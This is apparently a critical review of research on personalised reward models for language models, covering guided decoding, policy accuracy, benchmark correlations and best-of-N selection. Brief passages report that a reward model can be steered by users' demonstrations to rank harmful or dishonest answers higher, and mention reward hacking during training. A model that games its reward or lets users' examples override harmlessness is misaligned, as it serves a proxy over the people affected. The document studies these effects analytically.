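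PAD also assumes that people can describe what they want. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this assumption using the instructions that PRISM's participants had each written for their ideal assistant. Answers generated with those instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. The test used language models to imitate the participants' preferences, but the results suggest that a few choices can reveal more than a written description.

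### Reading the comparisons as examples

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) put a user's labelled comparisons in the reward model's input, before the answer to be scored. Their model, ICRM, was trained on inputs containing 1 to 16 comparisons. It has no user-specific weights to fit, and new comparisons change its scores immediately.

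ICRM returns two numbers for each answer, a utility u and a confidence s. For a pair of answers, it combines them into

μ = σ(u1 − u2) and τ = softplus(s1) + softplus(s2) + 1,

where softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)), which is always positive. These define a Beta distribution, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ, over the probability that the user prefers answer 1. Its mean is μ, the usual Bradley-Terry prediction, and a larger τ makes it narrower. At μ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.16 if τ is 5 and 0.06 if τ is 50.

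The training loss favours a high probability for the correct label but penalises distributions that are far from uniform. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so it weakens as the evidence grows. Hong and colleagues prove that for a single training pair the loss is lowest at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ) and τ = 2 + N/λ.

With λ at 0.1, the best μ is 0.92 after one demonstration and 0.994 after 16, so it is not optimal for the model to be nearly certain after one demonstration. But this τ depends only on the number of demonstrations, not on whether they agree with one another.

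To test calibration, Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on a share of ICRM's demonstrations, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and counted how often the model then chose the reversed preference on new pairs about moral dilemmas. By their definition, a perfectly calibrated model would make 30% reversed choices when 30% of the labels were reversed. ICRM's average gap from this ideal was 9.9 points with 8 demonstrations and 7.6 with 64, smaller than for a language model prompted to act as a judge.

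Whether a reward model should match the proportion of conflicting labels depends on why the labels disagree. If a group of users is split 70 to 30, matching that split represents the group faithfully. But if one user has a firm preference and mislabels 30% of the pairs by accident, the best prediction follows the majority of the labels every time, and a model that matches the split would repeat the user's mistakes. ICRM assumes that all the demonstrations reflect one shared criterion, which is closer to the second case.

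The multi-objective test mixes two kinds of demonstrations, one favouring helpful answers to harmless requests and the other favouring refusals of dangerous ones. As the share of the first kind increased, ICRM's accuracy rose smoothly on harmless requests and fell smoothly on dangerous ones. The hypervolume, computed here from the two accuracies with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.94 with 4 demonstrations to 0.99 with 32. A version trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the same demonstrations rose from 0.89 to 0.93. Because the two kinds of request are different prompts, a reward model can be right about both, and a hypervolume of 0.99 means that ICRM nearly was. The test therefore shows that the demonstrations control the model, but not how it would settle a conflict between two preferences over the same answer.

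ICRM can follow demonstrations that contradict its training. When every demonstration favoured the more harmful or dishonest answer, it ranked that kind of answer higher in up to 89% of new pairs. A service that personalises in this way would need a separate harmlessness reward that users' examples can't change.

ICRM also needs many demonstrations to judge general quality well. On RM-Bench it scored 60.5% with one demonstration, 67.4% with 16 and 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% with none. These demonstrations came from the benchmark's own categories, not from individual users, so how much ICRM can learn about one person from ten choices remains untested. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a personal reward model should be trained on a new user's examples, not just given them as input.

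## Does a more accurate reward model steer better?

Researchers mostly compare personal reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, assuming that a more accurate model will also steer text better. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, using LoRe, PReF, VPL and several simpler rewards for guided decoding. They conclude that accuracy hardly predicts how well a reward steers, and that with larger base models, putting examples of the user's choices in the prompt works better than guided decoding. Their evidence for the second conclusion is stronger.

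### Policy accuracy

The study uses PRISM and two other datasets, TLDR and Pref-LaMP. TLDR contains summaries of Reddit posts with simple preferences about style. Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from titles that researchers gave their own papers. For each dataset, they trained the shared part of every reward model on one group of users, then fitted the personal part to new users (31 for TLDR, 139 for PRISM and 126 for Pref-LaMP). The reward models were small, with 135 million parameters for TLDR and half a billion for the other two datasets, while the base models had up to 7 billion. Decoding followed ARGS, with lambda setting the strength of steering.

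Reward model accuracy depends only on the scores of finished answers, whereas ARGS relies on the scores of unfinished ones. Rezk and colleagues therefore apply the decoding rule to the labelled answers themselves. Each answer gets the score

sum over its tokens of [log(base probability) + lambda × reward of the text up to that token],

and policy accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

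Suppose two three-token answers are equally probable under the base model and lambda is 1. After each token, the reward model gives the preferred answer rewards of 0, 0 and 2, and the rejected answer 1, 1 and 1. It ranks the finished answers correctly, 2 against 1. But the decoding score includes the sum of the rewards, which is 2 for the preferred answer and 3 for the rejected one, so it favours the rejected answer. The pair is therefore correct under reward model accuracy but wrong under policy accuracy.

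A reward model can also have poor policy accuracy for a reason that does not affect the text ARGS generates with it. Adding 1 to every score has no effect on training, or on ARGS, where the candidates at each step are equally long. But policy accuracy counts the extra 1 once per token, which favours the longer answer in each pair.

### Results on TLDR and PRISM

The table shows the results on TLDR for the smallest and largest base models. MPU trains a small network for each user. The two shared rewards use everyone's labels, and one of them averages the scores at all tokens instead of using the score at the last token. PAL had the highest reward model accuracy, 87.0%, but doesn't support ARGS.

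| Method | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M base | Policy accuracy, 1.7B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| MPU, averaged version | 77.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Shared reward, last token | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Shared reward, token average | 38.7% | 53.1% | 62.5% |
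| No reward | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

LoRe kept almost all of its accuracy, while every other method fell below the base model without a reward. MPU ranked more than three quarters of the finished summaries correctly, but its policy accuracy was close to chance.

Part of the shortfall may be an artefact of how Rezk and colleagues computed the scores. They averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens for the unguided base model but summed them for the guided scores, which favours short answers. GenARM and the token-average reward have almost identical policy accuracies at every size, although one ranks 54% of the pairs correctly and the other 39%. That would make sense if both rewards had very little weight, so that the figures mostly reflected the base model with summed log-probabilities. If so, the drop from 62% to 53% with the smallest base model has little to do with reward models.

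On PRISM, the last-token shared reward ranked 77.9% of the test pairs correctly, more than any personal reward. Its policy accuracy was 64.5% with all four base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The reward must therefore have dominated the score, and the 13-point drop from ranking accuracy probably comes from adding up prefix scores.

Rezk and colleagues write that every personal method fell short of the shared reward in policy accuracy, but their table contradicts this. VPL led by 66.4% to 64.5% with the smallest base model and by 65.7% to 64.5% with the next, then trailed by less than a point with the two largest. These differences mean little because the researchers, to save computation, used only one test pair per user, or 139 in all, so VPL's largest lead amounts to fewer than three pairs. The 139 pairs are also unusual, since the shared reward's accuracy was 77.9%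 on them but 64.5% on the full set of test pairs, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

### How weak is the correlation?

Rezk and colleagues use Kendall's tau to compare how reward model accuracy and policy accuracy rank the methods. Tau is the share of method pairs that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs agree. Tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on TLDR and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, depending on the base model.

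Each of these correlations is based on eight methods. Ranking eight methods at random would typically give a tau about 0.29 away from zero, so the reported values are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. They also depend on how tau is calculated. The average accuracies in the paper's tables give a tau of −0.14 to 0.21 on TLDR and 0.14 to 0.43 on PRISM. The published values may instead treat repeated training runs as separate points.

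The methods also differ in too many ways for the correlation to isolate the effect of accuracy. Rezk and colleagues had to adapt some of the code. They trained PReF on PRISM's real labels instead of simulated ones and changed how it sets its starting values. LoRe normally builds on a finished reward model, but here it started from a small general language model. Rezk and colleagues also note that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its published PRISM results because of a data preparation problem. That may help explain why LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM disappeared when Lee and colleagues reran it.

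The study shows that a reward model can rank finished answers well and still lose most of that benefit when the decoding rule adds up its scores for unfinished ones. This is a reason to measure policy accuracy before using a reward model in ARGS.

### Comparing the output with what users wrote

Ranking existing answers correctly is different from writing good ones, and Pref-LaMP tests the writing directly. The base model reads a research paper's abstract and writes a title, which a program compares with the title the author chose.

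The main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Suppose the author's title is "Faster Training of Graph Networks" and the base model writes "A Method for Faster Graph Training". They share three words, which is 3/6 of the generated title and 3/5 of the author's. The usual version of ROUGE-1 takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions, which is 0.55 here, or 55 on a scale of 100.

The next table shows the results with the 7-billion-parameter base model. The self-judged win rate is how often a reward model scored the title it had guided above the unguided one. LoRe appears twice because it can be trained in two ways.

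| Method | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy | Self-judged win rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | – | – | – | 45.46 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 99.8% | 45.17 |
| Shared reward, last token | 85.0% | 69.1% | 99.9% | 45.96 |
| Shared reward, token average | 84.7% | 78.4% | 84.4% | 38.91 |
| LoRe, joint training | 65.6% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 45.97 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 66.5% | 96.3% | 41.07 |
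| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 55.5% | 45.82 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 48.4% | 37.57 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | – | 47.42 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 48.90 |

None of the measures on the left predicts ROUGE-1. The reward with the best policy accuracy produced some of the worst titles. PReF ranked titles no better than chance but came within 0.15 ROUGE-1 points of the best reward. Across the four base models, tau between ROUGE-1 and each of the other measures ranged from −0.19 to −0.02.

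Guided decoding is often tested by scoring its outputs with the same reward that steered them, and the self-judged win rates here show how this can mislead. GenARM improved nearly every title by its own reward, but its overlap with the authors' titles was 0.29 points lower than without steering, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Khanov and colleagues' main result for ARGS relied on the same kind of self-grading. A win rate also ignores the size of the improvement, so a search that raises the reward very slightly every time would score 100%.

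### What the title test can show

Several of the rewards seem to have had almost no effect on the text. With the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the last-token shared reward, LoRe and the averaged version of MPU all reached a ROUGE-1 of 45.47 and tied on a second measure of word overlap, even though their reward model accuracies were 85%, 66% and 67%. The base model very likely wrote nearly the same titles with all three. Differences of hundredths of a point then determine the order of such methods, so a correlation based on that order is weak evidence about whether accuracy improves steering.

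The tuning may have caused this. Rezk and colleagues chose lambda partly by its effect on ROUGE-1, so when a reward made the titles worse, the tuning tended to give that reward less weight.

All three methods still scored 1.6 points above the unguided base model, possibly because of a detail of the decoding program, such as how it ends a title. A constant difference of that sort would also explain how a reward could score 99.9% of guided titles above unguided ones while barely influencing the guided ones. Running ARGS with lambda at zero would show whether the decoding program causes the difference.

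The low averages for VPL and for LoRe with alternating training vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 14.2 and 8.4 points. If each method had three runs, these figures would fit two runs scoring about 46 and a third scoring much lower, about 21 for VPL and 31 for LoRe. Occasional failures of this kind would be a serious fault in a product, but they are a different problem from steering badly in a typical run.

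The comparisons in Pref-LaMP also teach the reward models to match titles to abstracts, which is of little use for this task. In each pair, the rejected title is the real title of another paper with a similar abstract. A reward model can usually pick the right title by its fit with the abstract, without any information about the author, and the shared rewards did so 85% of the time. But the base model already writes titles that fit, so a reward for fit adds little, however accurate it is. Accuracy would measure personal taste only if the rejected titles fit the same abstract in another author's style. Rezk and colleagues first tried rejected titles written by a language model, but switched to human titles because simple classifiers could spot the machine-written ones.

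Each method is also scored against a single published title, although the author might have been just as happy with one that shares only two words with it. This adds noise to every method's score, but it shouldn't favour one method over another unless their vocabulary differs systematically.

### Examples in the prompt as a rival

The best titles came from a method with no reward model. It finds the eight of the author's earlier comparisons that are most relevant to the new abstract and adds them to the base model's prompt. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised ROUGE-1 by 3.4 points over the unguided model and by 2.9 over guidance with the best reward. Eight comparisons chosen at random raised it by 2.0 points over the unguided model.

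Small base models could not use the examples well:

| Base model | No reward | Best reward | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.3 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5B | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3B | 44.9 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

Some of the gain may come from vocabulary instead of style. Researchers write many papers on related subjects, so a title from a similar abstract by the same person is likely to contain words that the new title needs, such as the name of a method. Those matching words raise the ROUGE-1 score. For users who ask about unrelated things each time, the retrieved text would contain fewer words to reuse.

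The result seems to conflict with the experiments on PAD, where steering beat a preference written in the prompt, but the setups differed. The prompts in those experiments described the preference but gave no examples, GPT-4 judged the answers, and PAD's reward model had 8 billion parameters instead of half a billion. Reading eight abstracts with every request also takes extra computation, though it doesn't require running a second model at each token. A developer with a capable base model and a few labelled choices per user should try retrieved examples first, and deploy a personal reward model only if it beats them.

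### A benchmark with a more favourable result

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about accuracy. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers the list and one that avoids it. The benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the first answer higher.

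Gemini 3 Flash itself had the best result, 75.94% on lifestyle questions, and scored slightly lower on arts and society. When it could read the user's list, it reached 98% to 99%, so the pairs are easy for a judge who knows what the user wants.

In the main tests, the reward models were given no information about the user. They could still beat chance because many users want things that most people like. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. Human raters gave them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well what most people like predicts what a particular user likes. Simply adding a user's history to the input made the general reward models less accurate.

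Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to steer a half-billion-parameter base model, once with best-of-16 sampling and once with reinforcement learning. A larger language model rated how well the outputs covered each user's list, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without steering, the base model scored 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
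| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Ma and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted Kendall's tau, which counts mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily. For their benchmark, tau was 0.34 with best-of-16 and 0.48 with reinforcement learning. For accuracy on two older personal benchmarks, it was between −0.15 and 0.09. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer.

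That claim is too strong. The most accurate model came first in both tests, but the least accurate one, which barely beats chance, came second in both. The unweighted tau for this table is 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for reinforcement learning, close to the values that Rezk and colleagues call weak. With only six models, random rankings would typically give a tau about 0.36 above or below zero. The paper offers narrow confidence intervals as evidence that the rankings are robust, but those intervals reflect how precisely it measured each model's accuracy, not the uncertainty from having so few models.

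The two studies therefore differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. There are also two reasons to expect accuracy to matter more in Ma and colleagues' test. First, best-of-16 only requires the reward model to rank finished answers, which is what accuracy measures, whereas ARGS also depends on prefix scores. Second, Ma and colleagues used the same questions and lists of wishes to measure accuracy and to judge the steered text. In Pref-LaMP, accuracy measures how well the reward model judges whether a title belongs to an abstract, while the final test measures how many of the author's words the base model predicts.

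### When accuracy does predict the result

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared reward models that differed mainly in accuracy. They trained ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same comparisons, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. Accuracy correlated with the share of the achievable improvement that a proxy delivered, with a tau of 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for reinforcement learning.

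When two reward models differ only in the amount of label noise in their training data, the more accurate one usually steers better, at least with best-of-N. This result is relevant to a developer deciding whether to clean up a dataset. It is less relevant to choosing between models from different laboratories, with different architectures and training data, because such models can make equally many mistakes of quite different kinds. Even when only the label noise varied, reward models of similar accuracy sometimes gave clearly different results.

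How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the test questions. For best-of-N on maths problems, accuracy on maths comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety comparisons. A developer who wants to steer medical answers should therefore measure accuracy on medical questions.

Reinforcement learning provides a starker example. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement before choosing an answer. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with the first kept improving, while one trained with the second collapsed. The second model more often chose the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's use of bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices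 had an explanation that missed the real difference between the answers, compared with 40% for the first model. The policy could then exploit these bad reasons during training.

Later papers reported similar results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that higher accuracy on familiar data did not necessarily lead to better training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy measures that account for how harmful each error is predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

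For token-by-token steering, the decoding method can matter as much as the reward model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) used controlled decoding to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering with the Skywork reward model made the answers worse even at low strength, and steering with UltraRM hardly improved them. Controlled decoding uses an extra network to predict the final reward, and this network can fail on new text even when the reward model is good. The reward model's accuracy does not measure how well the extra network predicts.

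### Accurate rewards that barely differ

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. It ranks every pair correctly, but a training algorithm gets hardly any signal from it.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reinforcement learning. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the language model itself would write to a prompt. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

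a constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3).

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, regardless of the reward model's accuracy. A second theorem covers a simplified language model with one adjustable number per answer. In this setting, there is always a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow. There is also always one that gets almost every pair wrong but makes training fast, because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

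Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM as the true reward and compressed its scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but a 2.8-billion-parameter language model improved more slowly when trained with it than with reward models that ranked only about two thirds of its answers correctly. Accuracy still mattered over longer training, when the less accurate reward models could lead to reward hacking.

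The theorem doesn't apply to best-of-N, which involves no training and uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small the differences between its scores.

When steering follows the exponential formula, small differences in reward weaken the reward's effect, but the developer can usually compensate by lowering beta. At beta 1, a difference of 0.002 multiplies an answer's odds by 1.002. At beta 0.001, it multiplies them by about 7.4. Scaling up the rewards in this way did not help in Razin and colleagues' preliminary training experiments, possibly because it also amplifies the noise in each training step. Guided decoding has no training steps, so it avoids that problem, but a single beta cannot suit a reward model whose scores are close together on some prompts and spread out on others.

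Another of their results does matter for best-of-N. A reward model trained on answers from the UltraFeedback dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model under training. A second reward model, trained on that language model's own answers, ranked 63% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the language model's pairs correctly. If these accuracies hold however much better one draft is than the other, the second reward model would capture 32% of the possible gain in best-of-two and the first only 17%, even though the first is far more accurate on UltraFeedback.

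Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on the steered model's own answers. Their reward models differed only in label noise, which probably lowers accuracy on all kinds of text. When reward models are trained on different data, it is safer to test them on drafts from the base model they will steer.

### Steering without training a reward model

If the user can state a preference in words, the base model's own probabilities can take the place of a reward model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, score each draft by

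(1 − lambda) × log(probability given the question) + lambda × log(probability given the question and the preference).

Apart from an optional discount for later tokens, this needs only two passes of the base model over each draft. At lambda 1, the formula favours the draft that the base model finds most probable given the preference. A larger lambda favours drafts that the preference makes more probable than they were without it. Zhang and colleagues set lambda to 20 by default.

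In one of their examples, a user asks for enjoyable ways to study maths but dislikes games. Suppose one draft suggests a study group, and its log-probability is −40 without the preference and −38 with it. Another draft suggests a points system, and its log-probability is −35 without the preference and −36 with it. At lambda 1, the points system scores higher, at −36 against −38. At lambda 20, the study group scores 0 and the points system scores −55, so the program keeps the study group.

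With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and best-of-16, REAR raised the score on a test of following stated preferences from 67.0 to 74.1. A tree search that also applied REAR to unfinished drafts reached 77.7. On a benchmark with more detailed preferences, the gains were much smaller, from 75.3 to 76.3 with best-of-16 and 76.8 with tree search. In another comparison using best-of-N, REAR beat an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on three of four tasks, although the Skywork model does well on RewardBench. A reward model that ranks general quality accurately may still give too little weight to one user's unusual request.

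REAR can only amplify the base model's existing ability to interpret a preference. When Zhang and colleagues inserted 100 turns of other conversation between the preference and the question, the unguided score fell from 67.0 to 4.0, and REAR with tree search raised it only to 7.2. Like PAD, REAR depends on users being able to describe what they want.

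## Picking the best of many drafts with a personal reward model

Some users can provide a long record of their own writing instead of describing what they want. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) trained reward models on such records and used them to pick the best of up to 30 drafts (best-of-N). They also derived a formula that predicts the gain from best-of-N, given the correlation between a reward model's scores and the true reward.

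### Scoring drafts against the user's own text

The experiments cover five writing tasks. The two short tasks are news headlines and research paper titles. The three long ones are abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, all taken from *LongLaMP* (2024), a benchmark for longer personal writing. Zhang and He chose the users with the longest histories, 30 for each short task and 20 for each long one. The headline writers had about 800 articles each.

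For each article in a writer's history, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model is given a few of the writer's other headlines and drafts up to 30 new ones. A program scores each draft by its overlap with the headline the writer used, so nobody has to label comparisons. The score is the average of ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and ROUGE-L, which counts the longest series of shared words in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the writer's headline is "Storm closes city schools" and a draft is "City schools close as storm hits", they share three words, but at most two in the same order. The ROUGE-1 is 0.6 and the ROUGE-L is 0.4, so the draft's score is 0.5.

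The reward model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted with LoRA, learns to predict this score from the article and the draft. Its input does not include the writer's headline. Training uses 80% of each user's data. On the remaining 20%, the same ROUGE average is the true reward.

### From correlation to gain

A perfect chooser would always pick the draft with the highest true reward. To bound its gain, Zhang and He assume that rewards have light tails, meaning that extreme values are rare. For drafts with mean reward μ and spread σ, the average of exp(t × (reward − μ)) must be at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ just meets this condition. The bound then takes four steps, in which a draft's lead is its reward minus μ:

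1. The exponential curves upwards, so exp(t × the best draft's average lead) is at most the average of exp(t × the best draft's lead).
2. The best draft is one of N, so that average is at most the sum over all N drafts, which is at most N × exp(t²σ²/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives: average lead ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N).

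The expected reward of the best draft is therefore at most

μ + σ × c × √(ln N), with c = √2.

This grows slowly. Going from 30 drafts to 900 raises the maximum gain by only 41%.

A real reward model picks the draft with the highest score, which may not be the best one. Suppose the average true reward rises in a straight line with the score, and their correlation is ρ. A draft whose score is 2 standard deviations above average then has a true reward that is 2ρ standard deviations above average. Everything the perfect chooser gains shrinks by the same factor:

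expected true reward ≈ μ + ρ × σ × c × √(ln N).

With σ at 0.1, c at √2 and 30 drafts, always choosing the best draft gains about 0.26. Choosing with a reward model gains 0.16 if its correlation is 0.61, and 0.05 if its correlation is 0.19. These figures are somewhat too high because √2 comes from an upper bound. For normally distributed rewards, the best of 30 drafts is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, not 2.61, so the three gains would be 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04.

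The formula predicts that a reward model captures a share ρ of the gain from always picking the best draft, regardless of σ, c or the number of drafts N.

### Collapsed users and negative correlations

Zhang and He identify two ways in which a reward model loses correlation. A user has "collapsed" if the correlation for that user is below 0.1, which typically happens when the model gives all of the user's drafts nearly the same score. On other occasions the correlation across the drafts for a single query is negative, so picking the highest-scoring draft tends to be worse than picking at random. For a whole population they replace ρ with an effective correlation:

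(share of users who have not collapsed) × (average correlation over those users' queries).

They split the second factor into separate averages over positive and negative queries, but adding the two gives the original factor. The share of negative queries helps diagnose a reward model but adds nothing to the forecast.

Collapse is most common among users whose drafts all have similar ROUGE scores. If a user's drafts range from 0.08 to 0.12, a model that predicts 0.10 for everything has almost no squared error left to reduce. Choosing the best draft depends only on the order of the predicted scores, but here that order was close to random. On headlines, the ordinary per-user reward model collapsed for 33% of the users with the narrower spreads of ROUGE scores and 7% of the rest. These users also have less to gain from a good choice, since the gain is proportional to σ. The formula uses one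 σ for everybody, although on product reviews σ was about 0.13 for collapsed users and 0.17 for normal ones.

A reward model trained on everyone's pooled data had a negative correlation on 46% of queries in the paper-title task. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, but a model with no information would have a negative correlation on half of the queries. With only about 17 different drafts per query, such a model would typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative. The observed averages were larger, at 0.30 on positive queries and −0.26 on negative ones, so some of the negative correlations are probably real.

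### One model for everyone or one for each user

The table shows results averaged over the five tasks. Forecast error is the average difference between the predicted and observed ROUGE scores, as a percentage of the observed score.

| Reward model | Collapsed users | Negative queries | Effective correlation | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 11% | 31% | 0.20 | 4.4% |
| Per-user | 15% | 25% | 0.19 | 2.7% |
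| Per-user, predicting variance | 0% | 6% | 0.61 | 1.7% |

Zhang and He describe a trade-off in which the pooled model is stable but impersonal, while the ordinary per-user model is more personal but erratic because it has less data. Their averages hardly support this. The pooled model had more negative queries than the per-user model, and on positive queries its average correlation was slightly higher, at 0.39 against 0.37. Which of the two is better depends on the task:

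| Task | Pooled | Per-user | Per-user, predicting variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.017 | 0.093 | 0.467 |
| Paper titles | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.307 |
| Abstracts | 0.110 | 0.363 | 0.754 |
| Reddit posts | 0.380 | 0.224 | 0.772 |
| Product reviews | 0.462 | 0.162 | 0.757 |

*(Effective correlation with ROUGE.)*

The pooled model's input contains the task, the article and the draft but nothing about the user, so it can only predict how close a draft will come to what a typical writer would have written. It was also trained with a different loss from the per-user models. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a shared model would do if its input included the user's history.

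Both kinds of model may also have learned the wrong distinction. On headlines, the ordinary per-user model's scores correlated at 0.79 with ROUGE, but its effective correlation within queries was 0.093. It had apparently learned mainly which articles tend to get high-scoring headlines, which doesn't help it choose between drafts for the same article.

### Predicting a variance

The remedy Zhang and He propose is a reward model that outputs a variance v as well as a predicted score m. For a draft with a ROUGE score of y, the main part of the training loss is

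½ log v + (y − m)² / (2v).

A large v reduces the penalty for errors, while the logarithm keeps the model from predicting a large variance everywhere. For a single draft, the best v is the squared error, (y − m)².

The loss pushes the predicted score m towards the target y with a force of (y − m)/v, where v is the predicted variance. Suppose the model typically misses by 0.2 on unpredictable drafts and by 0.02 on predictable ones, and has learned matching variances of 0.04 and 0.0004. The forces are then 5 and 50, so the predictable drafts have ten times as much influence on training. Ordinary squared error would instead give the unpredictable drafts ten times as much influence as the predictable ones. After training, the program ignores the variance and ranks drafts by m alone. Selection rules that used the variance, such as penalising uncertain drafts, did no better than this ranking.

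On average, the change eliminated collapse and cut negative queries from 25% to 6%. With 30 drafts, the new reward model closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random and perfect choice for two generators, one that reads a description of the user's style and one that reads both the description and past examples. With the standard generator, which reads only examples, the model closed about 49% of the gap on headlines, close to the effective correlation of 0.467, as the formula predicts.

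These gains from choosing among finished drafts are much larger than the gain Rezk and colleagues found by steering token by token. On paper titles, selection with the style-description generator raised ROUGE from 0.381 to 0.430, whereas the best reward in the token-by-token test added half a point out of 100 on titles that users had written. Scoring also adds little time, since a draft took 1.5 seconds to generate and 2.3 milliseconds to score.

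Predicting the variance may not explain all of the improvement. The loss also has a term that pushes the better of two drafts at least 0.02 above the worse one when both have ROUGE scores above 0.5. On headlines, random choice scored 0.129 and a model trained with squared error scored 0.139. Predicting the variance raised this to 0.156, and adding the extra term raised it to 0.179, so the term accounted for nearly half of the total gain over random choice. This is surprising because even the best of 30 headlines averaged 0.230, well below the term's threshold. Adding the same term to squared error made no difference.

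The training settings also differed. The variance model used one fifth of the ordinary per-user model's LoRA learning rate, trained for up to 15 passes over the data instead of 10, and used early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out data stop improving. Zhang and He describe only one held-out split, so they may have used the same queries to decide when to stop training and to evaluate the model.

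Their theoretical argument for the variance is also weaker than they suggest. They call it a proof that both failures become rarer, but it shows only that unpredictable examples lose influence. Whether this helps depends on why the examples are unpredictable. A program computes ROUGE exactly, so there are no careless labels to ignore. It makes sense to discount drafts that are unpredictable because nothing in the article reveals which words the writer will choose, but other drafts are merely hard to learn.

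In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed what can go wrong in the second case. They trained a network with the same loss to fit a simple wave with almost no noise. It fitted part of the curve well, assigned a high variance to the rest, and then largely stopped learning there. The fit was still poor after ten million training steps, while training with squared error gave a good fit after a hundred thousand. In a task of predicting how objects move, the examples that had little influence on training were the most important ones. Their remedy is to multiply each example's loss by a power of v, treated as a constant. A power of 0 leaves the loss unchanged, a power of 1 gives each example the same influence on m as under squared error, and 0.5 generally worked best.

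### A shared model that does improve with more drafts

A reward model can succeed at this task without predicting a variance or having parameters for individual users. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses one small network (2.8 million parameters) per dataset to rank up to 64 drafts. The network reads the generator's internal states for the request, the user's history and the draft. Its training loss is squared error on ROUGE-L scores that are standardised within each set of drafts to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the network can't reduce its loss by learning which requests get high scores.

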